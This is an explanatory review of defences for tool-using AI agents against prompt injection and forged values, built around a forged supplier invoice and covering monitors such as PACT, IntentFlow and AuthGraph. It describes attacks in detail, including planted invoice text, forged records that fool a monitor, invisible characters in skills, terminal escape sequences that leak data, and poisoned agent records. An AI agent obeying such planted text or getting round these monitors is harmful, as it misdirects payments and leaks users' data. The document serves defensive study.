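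In a simulated payment task, where other records contradicted the authorised invoice in a quarter of cases, PROVISO reached 88.48% utility and made unsafe transfers less than 0.4% of the time. On AgentDojo, using the open model Gemma 4 31B, it cut attack success to 0.28% with 87.63% benign utility. These are among the best combined results of any system discussed here. However, each new setting needs its own training data with labelled outcomes. Choosing between two full courses of action also requires a test environment that the software can reset, and a bank account cannot be reset. PROVISO's learned judgement is less certain than a fixed comparison, and Yan and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to it.

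### When the roles or the provenance are wrong

PACT's guarantee assumes that roles and provenance tags are correct. On 20 real tools, its software assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right provenance 77.4%. These percentages match 27 and 24 correct answers out of 31, so the sample may have been small. Still, a provenance error rate above 20% is high for a system that relies on provenance for every decision.

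Fan and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the roles to see how PACT would fail.

| Error introduced | Honest tasks allowed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of roles wrong at random | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 50% of roles wrong at random | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| Every content argument labelled as a target | 40.0% | 100% |
| Every target labelled as content | 100% | 40.0% |

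Random errors did limited damage, partly because some of PACT's policies apply regardless of role. Consistently treating authority-bearing arguments as content is much worse. Software that assigns roles from names could do this if, for example, it failed to recognise an unusual name for the account field in every tool from the same bank. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that automatic inference missed 25.9% of authority-bearing roles in tests of another monitor that checks each argument.

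Some mistakes only cause extra blocking. For instance, PACT blocks a call if the contract omits one of its arguments. According to Fan and colleagues, the most serious remaining error is giving a tool's output too much trust, because no later step corrects it. If someone labelled the invoice reader as an internal tool with the same trust as the user, the false account would pass every check.

An attacker can also try to cause the error. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that trusts a payee if the payee appeared earlier in the agent's history as the recipient or sender in a structured record. An attacker can plant text that the monitor's software reads as such a record, and the attacker's account then counts as a known payee even if the language model is not fooled. The proposed remedy is to trust a payee only if it came from a reliable source,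 such as the bank's directory, in reply to a lookup that the agent actually made. Planted text that imitates a reply then fails because it does not answer any lookup.

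## Wrong values that correct labels still allow

Even when every value has the right label, every argument has the right role, and the software applies every rule, some wrong values still get through. This is because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is true or whether the user wanted it.

### Two runs with the same labels

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, explain the limit in general terms. Their system, AuthGraph, uses only the user's request to work out which tools a task needs and which source may supply each sensitive argument. It then compares this with what the agent does. Let $\pi(t)$ be what such a monitor records about a run $t$, namely the names of the tools and the type of source behind each argument. If an honest run $t_h$ and an attacked run $t_a$ leave the same record, any monitor $D$ that decides from the record must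 treat them alike:

$$\pi(t_h) = \pi(t_a) \;\Rightarrow\; D(\pi(t_h)) = D(\pi(t_a))$$

In one example, a user asks an agent to invite Alice to a software project and says that her details are in a folder. Without an attack, the agent finds Alice's address there and invites her. In the attack, planted text in a file there gives a different address, and the agent invites the attacker. Both runs use the same tools and take the address from the same place. A rule that the address must come from the user would stop the attack, but it would also stop every legitimate run in which the user doesn't know the address.

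Wang, Li and Tian argue that these cases are not security violations, because the user chose to trust the file. They excluded two such cases, from a sample of 60, when scoring AuthGraph on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. About 40% of the tasks asked the agent to rely on outside content in this way, but most agents refused the planted instructions or did something else that exposed the attack. The exclusion is defensible, since software that overrode the user's choice of source would block a lot of legitimate work. But it also puts the forged Acme invoice out of scope, and the low count of two is weak evidence about that case, because the invoice contains no instruction for a model to refuse.

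To catch a wrong address, the monitor would need to see it and have something to compare it with. The right comparison depends on how the address is wrong.

### A trusted value that the user did not mean

A user asks an agent to send the third-quarter summary to "my manager". The agent looks in the company directory and picks the legal team's address. The directory is a trusted source, so a provenance check accepts the address. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Yulliwas Ameur, Pedro Mendes and Samia Bouzefrane, calls such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized".

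Outdated directories and old email threads can cause this without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that language models misinterpret users' intentions even when all the data is trusted. An insider could also cause it by planting a document that leads the agent to a colleague's address.

A check can catch the error only if it has information about who the user means by "my manager", which integrity labels don't contain. PACT's default rule would block the email, but it would also block an email to the manager's real address if that address came from the same directory.

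### How IntentFlow compares a value with the request

Ameur and colleagues built IntentFlow, a monitor that sits between an agent's planner and its tools, to make this comparison. For each task, GPT-4o-mini turns the user's request into an intent contract, a structured list of what the user authorised: the action, the expected recipient, file path, meeting participants, date or database query, and the roles that need protection. A directory the researchers wrote by hand maps phrases such as "my manager" to addresses.

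When the planner proposes a call, IntentFlow first undoes disguises such as lookalike letters and invisible characters. It then traces each value to its source and tests two conditions. An argument $a$ with value $v$ is safe for intent contract $I$ and provenance policy $P$ if and only if

$$\text{IntentAuthorizes}(v, a, I) \;\wedge\; \text{ProvenanceAllowed}(v, \text{role}(a), P)$$

For the summary, the legal team's address meets the second condition because the directory is trusted. It fails the first because the contract lists the manager's address, so IntentFlow blocks the call.

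The first condition accepts a value that matches the contract, but also any value that appears word for word in the request, even as part of a longer string. If the user typed manager@company.com, ager@company.com would pass too. The manager's identity now comes from the hand-written directory, so if that entry is out of date, IntentFlow will require the wrong person.

The full version of IntentFlow also keeps a list of known endpoints (the addresses of services that receive the agent's queries), checks the structure of database queries, and refuses calls it cannot resolve. The best figure depends on these protections as well as the two conditions.

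### Results on 200 attacks

The main test pairs each of its 200 attacks with an honest version of the same task. Ameur and colleagues wrote simplified versions of the rival defences themselves and marked them with "-style".

| Defence | Successful attacks, of 200 | Honest tasks completed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance alone | 101 (50.5%) | 200 |
| Intent alone, for four types of argument | 74 (37.0%) | 200 |
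| CaMeL-style | 74 (37.0%) | 200 |
| IntentFlow, two conditions only | 48 (24.0%) | 200 |
| Progent-style | 36 (18.0%) | 186 |
| IntentFlow, full version | 24 (12.0%) | 200 |

Adding intent to provenance halved the number of successful attacks, and the other protections halved it again. The full version completed 46 of 50 harder benign tasks, the same number as provenance alone.

The next table shows which attacks the full version stopped.

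| Field the attacker changed | Attacks | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient, participants, file path or endpoint | 126 | 0 |
| Email attachment | 8 | 0 |
| Database query | 34 | 0 |
| Date of a calendar event | 8 | 0 |
| Subject of an email | 8 | 8 |
| Description of a calendar event | 8 | 8 |
| Contents of a file | 8 | 8 |

The intent check alone stopped all 126 attacks in the first row. The structural checks stopped the database attacks, and the provenance check stopped at most the 16 attacks on attachments and dates. All 24 successful attacks changed text that the agent is allowed to take from documents.

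The 12.0% therefore depends on the mix of attacks. The same system would have scored 0% on a test without attacks on free text and 100% on a test with only those attacks. Two further versions of the test also gave exactly 12.0%, but only because the program that generates them always includes the same number of free-text attacks. The rate for provenance alone varied from 50.5% to 64.0%.

### Results on 50 trusted but unauthorised values

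A second set of 50 attacks uses only wrong values from trusted internal material.

| Wrong value | Cases | Provenance alone | Progent-style | CaMeL-style | IntentFlow, two conditions | IntentFlow, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Endpoint | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| File path | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Participant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
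| Authorised value, different purpose | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **All attacks that succeeded** | **50** | **50** | **39** | **0** | **11** | **0** |
| Honest tasks completed, of 50 | – | 50 | 46 | 34 | 50 | 50 |

With only the two conditions, IntentFlow failed on all ten endpoints. It had no list of known endpoints to compare them with, so it relied on their provenance, and their source was trusted.

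The CaMeL-style check blocked every attack by requiring each value to appear word for word in the request. It also refused 16 of the 50 honest tasks because the requests described a person (three tasks) or an endpoint (13 tasks) without giving the address. This result is weak evidence about CaMeL itself, because CaMeL's email rule checks where the address came from and would probably allow the legal team's address.

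### How much the IntentFlow tests show

In the main tests, the researchers gave IntentFlow correct intent contracts, correct argument roles and a flag on every malicious document. With a correct contract, the check compares the proposed address with the right answer, so the test's design almost guaranteed that it would stop all 50 trusted but unauthorised values. Checking provenance alone was equally bound to fail, since every document in that set was trusted. The test demonstrates the logic of the two conditions, but not how often an agent in ordinary use would pick the wrong trusted value.

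Ameur and colleagues checked one of these assumptions by having GPT-4o-mini write the contracts for all 400 tasks in the main test, and no decision changed. They attribute this partly to later steps that may hide extraction errors, and they do not report how accurate the contracts were.

The correct roles are a bigger advantage. In a test on 150 arguments from six outside connectors, automatic inference missed 25.9% of authority-bearing roles, and any argument whose role is missed skips the strict check. The researchers have not run IntentFlow with inferred contracts and inferred roles together.

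The paper's versions of rival systems leave out those systems' language models, and the paper makes no claim about which system is best. The tasks in the main test all come from one template generator.

The smaller tests give a mixed picture.

- On 20 attacks and 20 honest tasks adapted from AgentDojo, IntentFlow blocked every attack but refused five honest tasks, because its list of endpoints disagreed with the addresses in those tasks. The Progent-style check blocked 19 attacks and refused no honest task.
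- In a set devoted to endpoints, IntentFlow stopped all 30 attacks but completed only 14 of 30 honest requests. Letting unresolved endpoints through didn't help with the honest requests and admitted five attacks.
- Of 42 attacks designed with knowledge of IntentFlow, four succeeded, all by hiding the attacker's data in a free-text field. The researchers had built the defences with these kinds of attack in mind, so new ones might do better.
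- In a live test, GPT-4o-mini proposed the attacker's value in 17 of 110 attacked tasks. In 16 of the 17, the attacker had put the instruction in one document and the value in another. IntentFlow, running in a version that can refer doubtful calls to the user, blocked all 17.

### Another entry on an approved list

Suppose a bank's rule lets an agent transfer money only to saved payees, and the user has 40 of them. The user asks the agent to pay Acme, but the invoice gives the account of a decorator the user paid last year. The transfer goes through because that account is on the list. Attackers can profit only if their own account is saved. A dishonest former supplier's account already is, and a fraudster could get theirs saved by first making one small, honest sale to the user.

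The check has to identify which entry the request calls for. The label "from the bank's payee list" isn't enough, because it applies equally to all 40 entries. The list often has the information needed, since a payee record usually has a name next to the account. A rule that looked up Acme's row, instead of searching the whole list for the account number, would catch the decorator's account. It would not work for a request to "pay the plumber" if the user has saved two plumbers.

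The Progent-style check, which uses approved domains, has the same weakness. It allowed all 15 wrong recipients in the test above, presumably because the legal team's address ends in company.com, as the manager's does.

A rule about where a value must come from can also amount to a list of approved values. In AuthGraph's main example, a user asks for a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains a fake flight code. AuthGraph blocks the code because flight codes must come from the flight search. But the search returned two genuine flights, and either would pass this check. If text in one of the results led the agent to book the worse flight, the check would not stop the booking.

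Even a correct entry can be wrong if the agent uses it a second time. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a monitor whose permissions specify the tool, the source of each sensitive argument, the stage of the task at which a call may happen and how many times it may happen. The paper measures what each restriction adds, using 285 unauthorised calls from AgentDojo's banking tasks and from a set of attacks on agents' memories. The table gives the share of those calls that the monitor wrongly accepted.

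| What the permission fixes | Banking | Memory attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 89.29% | 89.05% |
| Also the source of each sensitive argument | 84.52% | 79.60% |
| Also the stage of the task | 45.24% | 39.80% |
| Also the number of uses | 5.95% | 0.00% |

Fixing the source removed only 23 of the 285 calls. That figure understates the value of provenance, because the researchers deliberately added repeated calls and calls made at the wrong stage. Still, a second payment of the same bill to the same account has the same provenance as the first, so only a count, not a label, can tell them apart.

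Five unauthorised calls passed all four restrictions. They came from one banking task in which the user's own request names the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". Li, Cao and Xiao call this an intrinsic limitation of checks on where a value came from.

### False content sent to the right recipient

Suppose the user asks the agent to email a summary of the Acme invoice to the company's accountant. The recipient comes from the user, but the body has to come from the invoice. If the invoice contains a false account number, the summary will too, and the accountant may then send money to that account, even though the agent never made a payment itself.

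Fan and colleagues exclude harmful text in permitted content arguments from PACT's guarantee, and Ameur and colleagues do the same for IntentFlow. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) uses "outcome manipulation" to mean attacks that change the result of a task without changing the task or the tools. Chang and colleagues point out that if the attacker also lets the user's task finish correctly, neither checking actions nor checking task completion will reveal the attack.

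The summary is correctly labeled as text from an outside file. But every accurate summary of an outside file has the same label, so the label gives no reason to stop this one.

Comparing an agent's summary with its source would catch some false content. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, planted text makes an agent report a total of $50 for a $500 invoice. Ordinary code could catch this error by comparing the reported total with the invoice's total field. But if the attacker wrote the whole invoice, the summary would match it, and a check would need facts from outside the document.

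Labels can help with a different problem, leaks through content. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent whose fixed plan is to send a reply drafted by a quarantined model. Planted text makes the model quote the user's notes in the reply. The recipient passes an integrity check, but a secrecy label on the notes could stop the email if the recipient is not allowed to read them.

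Sometimes the harm depends on what the receiving software does with the text. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on a command-line assistant. A user asked it about one customer in a spreadsheet, and a planted cell made the model put data from other rows into its answer, inside a control sequence that the Mac's Terminal program interprets. Terminal then sent the data out in a request to look up a web address. The agent had called no tool and had written only to its user's own screen. Preventing this requires knowing how Terminal treats such sequences, and ordinary code could strip them from every answer regardless of source.

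### A trusted source that someone has altered

The agent would naturally look up Acme's account in the bank's list of saved payees. Wang, Ma and colleagues assume that attackers cannot change such records. If an intruder changes Acme's entry, the agent will copy the false account from the source that the rules require. Wang, Li and Tian acknowledge the same gap in AuthGraph. An attacker who tampers with the flight search itself can supply any flight code, and the code will pass the source check because it came from that search.

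A source may also be trusted as a whole even though outsiders write parts of it. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a monitor with formally verified code, notes that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) considers Android agents that read a legitimate page with an attacker's document embedded in it. Recording the embedded document's origin separately would expose this attacker, but the paper does not treat a trusted origin as proof that the text is trustworthy.

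Ameur and colleagues tested a similar case with 40 attacks in which a trusted document contained a block of outside text. Provenance checks alone allowed all 40, because no label marked the document as malicious. IntentFlow's two conditions allowed 11, all database queries, and the full version allowed none. Comparing values with the request worked here because the request, or the contract made from it, contained the right value. A request like "pay the Acme invoice" doesn't specify an account, so it gives no correct account to compare against.

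Chang and colleagues give two examples of attacks that come through a trusted source. In the first, an employee sends an email with planted instructions, and the company's system trusts all internal mail. In the second, an attacker hides instructions in invisible characters inside a legitimate "skill", a file of instructions that extends what an agent can do. The user trusts the skill and would see nothing unusual when reading it on screen.

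An agent can also contaminate a trusted source, for example by copying a stranger's account number into the company's supplier list. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a monitor, SARA, that guards against a similar problem. It sorts each argument by what supports it: the user's request, the audited history of earlier calls, a safe default or nothing. If a value first appeared in text that prompted the agent to act, SARA still treats that text as its origin when the value reappears in a later tool result. This works only for changes that passed through the agent and fall within the monitor's history.

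ToolFence performed worst on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread planted text over several records that the agent reads during a long task. With Alibaba's Qwen3-max model, 29.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with none on AgentDojo. Li, Cao and Xiao explain that attackers can add fraudulent options to the records, which the agent then treats as legitimate next steps. The monitor can check whether a step follows the rules, but not whether the option belonged in the record.

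Checking for an altered source requires finding out who last changed the value and whether that person had the right to. Labels could provide some of this information if they recorded who wrote each entry instead of which system stores it. They would then show when a supplier had edited a shared list or when a block in an internal document came from an outsider. An intruder who changed Acme's account with a stolen staff login would still go undetected, because the label would correctly attribute the change to a staff account.

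## Checking a value against an independent source

The first time a user pays a supplier, the system may have only the account number on the supplier's invoice. Integrity labels mark that number as untrusted, so a strict rule blocks the payment whether the invoice is genuine or forged. To pay anyone new, the system needs endorsement, which means deliberately raising the trust given to a value after checking it. PACT's certificates can record this step, but the designer still has to choose a check that works.

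A check compares the value with a reference, and the attacker must not control both. Let $v$ be the account number and $w$ the reference. If $O(x)$ is the set of sources behind a value $x$, as in PACT, an independent check needs at least

$$O(v) \cap O(w) = \emptyset$$

If the user confirms the account by phoning the number printed on a forged invoice, the attacker answers, because the invoice supplied both the account and the phone number. Separate sources are not always enough, because a criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox can send an invoice and a later email confirming it.

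### The user's own words and the payee record

The simplest way for the user to endorse an account number is to type it into the request. This helps only if the user got the number from somewhere other than the invoice.

A protected payee record moves the check to when someone adds the supplier. After that, the agent can look up Acme by name and take the account from the record. AuthorityFlow's purification step can correct a blocked payment this way. Ordinary code can also compare the account number on the invoice with the record and stop the payment if they differ, since either Acme has changed banks or the invoice is forged.

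Adding a payee is itself an endorsement. If the agent can add one straight from an invoice, an attacker only has to succeed once for every later payment to "Acme" to go to the false account under a trusted label. Adding or changing a payee therefore needs a stricter check than paying an existing one.

### Limits on the value

A system can also accept an untrusted value because the attacker has little choice over it, as FIDES does with yes-or-no answers.

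Account numbers leave an attacker too many options, but a limit can make an amount safe enough to accept, and a bank can enforce that limit outside the agent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), which covers instant transfers in euro, requires banks to let customers set a maximum per day or per payment and to refuse any payment that would exceed it. Customers can change the maximum at any time, so the protection is weaker if the agent can also access the account's settings.

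### Confirmation prompts that hid the problem

Asking the user to approve a payment works as a check only if the user can judge the value. In Choi and colleagues' demonstrations, the browser agent's approval prompt did not name the button it was about to click, and the coding agents' approval prompts repeated the model's mistaken reasons, such as a fix credited to a maintainer who had never written one. The researchers note that a developer could have caught the forged code review by checking the pull request outside the agent, but that would defeat the purpose of having an agent review it.

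In all three attacks, the correct information existed outside the model. The browser agent's software had a map from each number to the real button, GitHub had a record of the comment's real author, and the log of tool calls had no entry for fetching the code. If ordinary code had filled in the prompts from these records, the user would have seen the words "Buy Now" or the stranger's username.

For a payment, the prompt should show the exact account and amount that the software will send, where each came from, and how they differ from past payments. For the Acme invoice, it might read:

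> Pay $1,200 to account 9034. Both numbers come from acme-invoice.pdf, which arrived by email today. Your last six payments to Acme went to account 4471.

The last sentence gives the user the clearest reason to refuse. A new supplier has no past payments, so the prompt can only warn that the account is new, which would also be true for a genuine bill. The user then has to find another source to check the account against.

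The call that runs must also be the one the user approved. IntentFlow, the monitor that compares values with the user's request, computes a fingerprint of each call it validates and checks the fingerprint again just before the tool runs. If the account in the call has changed since then, the fingerprints differ and the call does not run.

### Planning when to ask

Frequent approval prompts also cause the fatigue that Willison warned about. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* presents Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES and designed to ask for approval less often. Its planner knows each tool's rules and the label of its own context, so it can look for steps that need no approval. Before it reads hidden untrusted text, it must explain why it needs to and list the calls it will make afterwards.

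The agent can then ask the user to endorse the text, which makes the text trusted and keeps the context trusted. Or it can read the text without endorsement, which lowers the context's label, so every later sensitive call needs approval. For an honest email with ten tasks in it, the user answers one question under the first option and ten under the second. If no sensitive call follows, the second option requires no questions.

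To compare agents, the researchers count the calls that break the label rules, since each would need a person's approval. If $v(\tau_i)$ is the number of such calls in the agent's run on task $i$, the share of $n$ tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals is

$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{\, i : \text{task } i \text{ succeeds and } v(\tau_i) \le k \,\}\big|$$

They ran AgentDojo's tasks five times with each agent. These are the averages with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

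| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every sensitive call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Label rules only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels produced most of the reduction in approvals, and Prudentia's planning reduced them only a little further than FIDES did. Planning made a larger difference with o4-mini, where Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, although Prudentia also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

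The researchers also used WASP, a set of attacks on agents that browse copies of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack diverted it, while attacks diverted the undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site. But the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post. Neither task requires a value from untrusted text, so the result is weak evidence of how Prudentia would handle paying bills.

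All these figures assume that the person answering always judges correctly, which is a bigger assumption when one answer covers more. A user who endorses the email with ten tasks vouches for everything in it and, if the seventh task is a bill, could easily overlook a false account number in it. Ten separate approvals could show that number by itself, next to the transfer, though a tired user might still miss it.

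The researchers considered a similar shortcut for secrecy, letting the user release a secret document for general use. They rejected it because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so they ask about each call instead. The same reasoning seems to apply to account numbers, so endorsing a whole document makes more sense for a list of tasks than for payment details.

### IntentFlow with a user to ask

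*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tests a variant of IntentFlow that refers some doubtful values to the user instead of blocking them. The variant still blocks values that appear only in a document marked as malicious, service addresses that contradict the request, and dangerous database commands. In the test on service addresses, the variant completed 28 of 30 honest requests, compared with 14 for the standard version. Neither version let an attack through.

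The scoring counted every question to the user as approved if the task was honest and refused if it was an attack. On the set of 50 wrong values from trusted sources, the variant also stopped every attack, but in 40 cases it relied on asking this simulated user, who never makes a mistake. The researchers did not study user fatigue or attempts to deceive the user, and they list a study of confirmation as future work.

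### Invoice fraud without an agent

People who pay bills face the same attack. In invoice redirection, a fraudster poses as a supplier, often by imitating or taking over its email account, and sends a bill or a notice of new bank details. The payer then logs in properly and authorises the transfer. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) covers the wider category of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster poses as a genuine payee to trick someone into sending money.

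The FBI recorded $3 billion in losses in 2025 from business email compromise, a category that includes invoice redirection, and CyberScoop reports that most of this fraud went through wire transfers. The *Joint report on payment fraud* (2025), from the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority, put losses on credit transfers at €2.2 billion in 2024, up 16%. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) gives a higher total from the same report and says that manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent credit transfers. Customers bore 85% of the losses, according to Mondaq's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*.

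The ECB and EBA report also describes fraudsters who manipulate legitimate users into authenticating fraudulent payments. Strong login checks confirm who is paying but don't verify that the account belongs to the right payee. They therefore also fail to catch the fraud when an agent pays a forged invoice with its user's valid credentials.

UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade body, reports that losses from invoice and mandate scams fell to record lows in 2025, and credits the industry's investment in fraud prevention. But authorised push payment fraud as a whole rose 19% that year, according to Computer Weekly. The figures do not show which measures reduced the invoice scams.

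Companies commonly use a call-back check. Before paying a new or changed account, an employee phones the supplier on a number from an earlier contract or another source that predates the invoice, and asks the supplier to read out the account number. An attacker then has to control both the invoice and the phone call. An agent can hold the payment until the user has made the call, but it should not take the phone number from its mailbox, where the attacker may have planted one.

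### What a bank's name check catches

Banks in the EU used to route transfers by account number alone and had no duty to check the payee's name. Under Regulation 2024/886, banks in euro-area countries have had to offer free verification of payee for transfers in euro since 9 October 2025. Banks in other member states have until 9 July 2027.

Verification of Payee runs after the payer enters the details and before they can authorise the transfer. The timing matters because an instant transfer arrives within ten seconds, and the payer may be unable to recover the money. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which compares them with its own records. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible results: a match, a close match, no match, or verification not possible. The payer sees the name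 on the account if the match is close, and a warning that the money may go to someone else if there is no match.

The payer can continue after any result, and the money then goes to the account number given. A bank that carried out the check properly is not liable if the number was wrong, but one that didn't must refund a payment that went to the wrong account as a result. Businesses can also opt out of the check when they submit payments as a batch, which is how a company might have an agent pay its monthly bills.

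| Forged Acme invoice | Likely result of the name check |
|---|---|
| Attacker's account in an unrelated name; the agent submits "Acme", as in the user's request | Caught: no match |
| Attacker's account in a name similar to Acme's | A close match, which a hurried user may accept |
| Attacker's account; the agent submits a payee name that the attacker also put on the invoice | Missed: the name and account match |
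| Acme's real account with an inflated amount | Missed: the check ignores amounts |

In the third row, too, a value is checked against its own source. If the agent copies both the name and the account from the invoice, the bank compares two values the attacker chose. The software should therefore submit the name from the user's request and show the bank's answer directly to the user. If the answer goes only to the agent, which has read the forged invoice, the agent may treat a mismatch as harmless.

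The regulation also covers payment initiation services, firms that place payment orders from accounts their customers hold elsewhere. If such a firm supplies the name or account number itself, it must ensure that the information is correct. This duty could apply to a company whose agent pays its customers' bills, if the law treats the company as a payment initiation service. An agent that fills in the user's own online banking form might count as the payer instead.

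Annual fraud figures do not yet show how much the check helps. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) covers a year in which the duty to run the check applied for only the last twelve weeks.

### Three designs for the Acme invoice

Suppose Acme's real account is 4471, and a forged invoice gives 9034.

| Design | What the attacker must control | What the user must do |
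|---|---|---|
| The user names the account | Wherever the user looks up the number | Get the number from somewhere other than the invoice, and include it in every request |
| The agent uses a payee record | Acme's entry in the record, or the check that someone makes when adding Acme | Check the account once, and again whenever Acme's details change |
| The user confirms the payment | For a new supplier, only the invoice, unless the user checks elsewhere | Compare the account with an outside reference before every payment |

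In the first design, the user phones Acme, gets 4471 and types it into the request. The agent never uses 9034. To succeed, the attacker would have to reach the user earlier, perhaps with a letter announcing a new account.

In the second case, the agent looks up Acme in the record, and the software compares the 4471 there with the 9034 on the invoice and stops because they don't match. If Acme is a new supplier, the record has no entry, so the agent has to ask the user to add one. A call-back check then takes one phone call and protects every later bill, but an attacker who gets through it receives every later payment until someone notices.

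Confirmation works well if the user has paid Acme before, because the prompt can show the previous account next to the new one. For a first payment, a user who compares the prompt with the invoice will see account 9034 in both and approve the payment. A bank's name check would make the attack harder, since the attacker would need an account in a name that could pass for Acme's.

For someone who pays the same suppliers every month, a payee record gives the most protection for the work involved, with confirmation needed only for mismatches and new payees. For a single payment, naming the account is simpler. Neither method checks the amount, so a payment limit at the bank is still useful.
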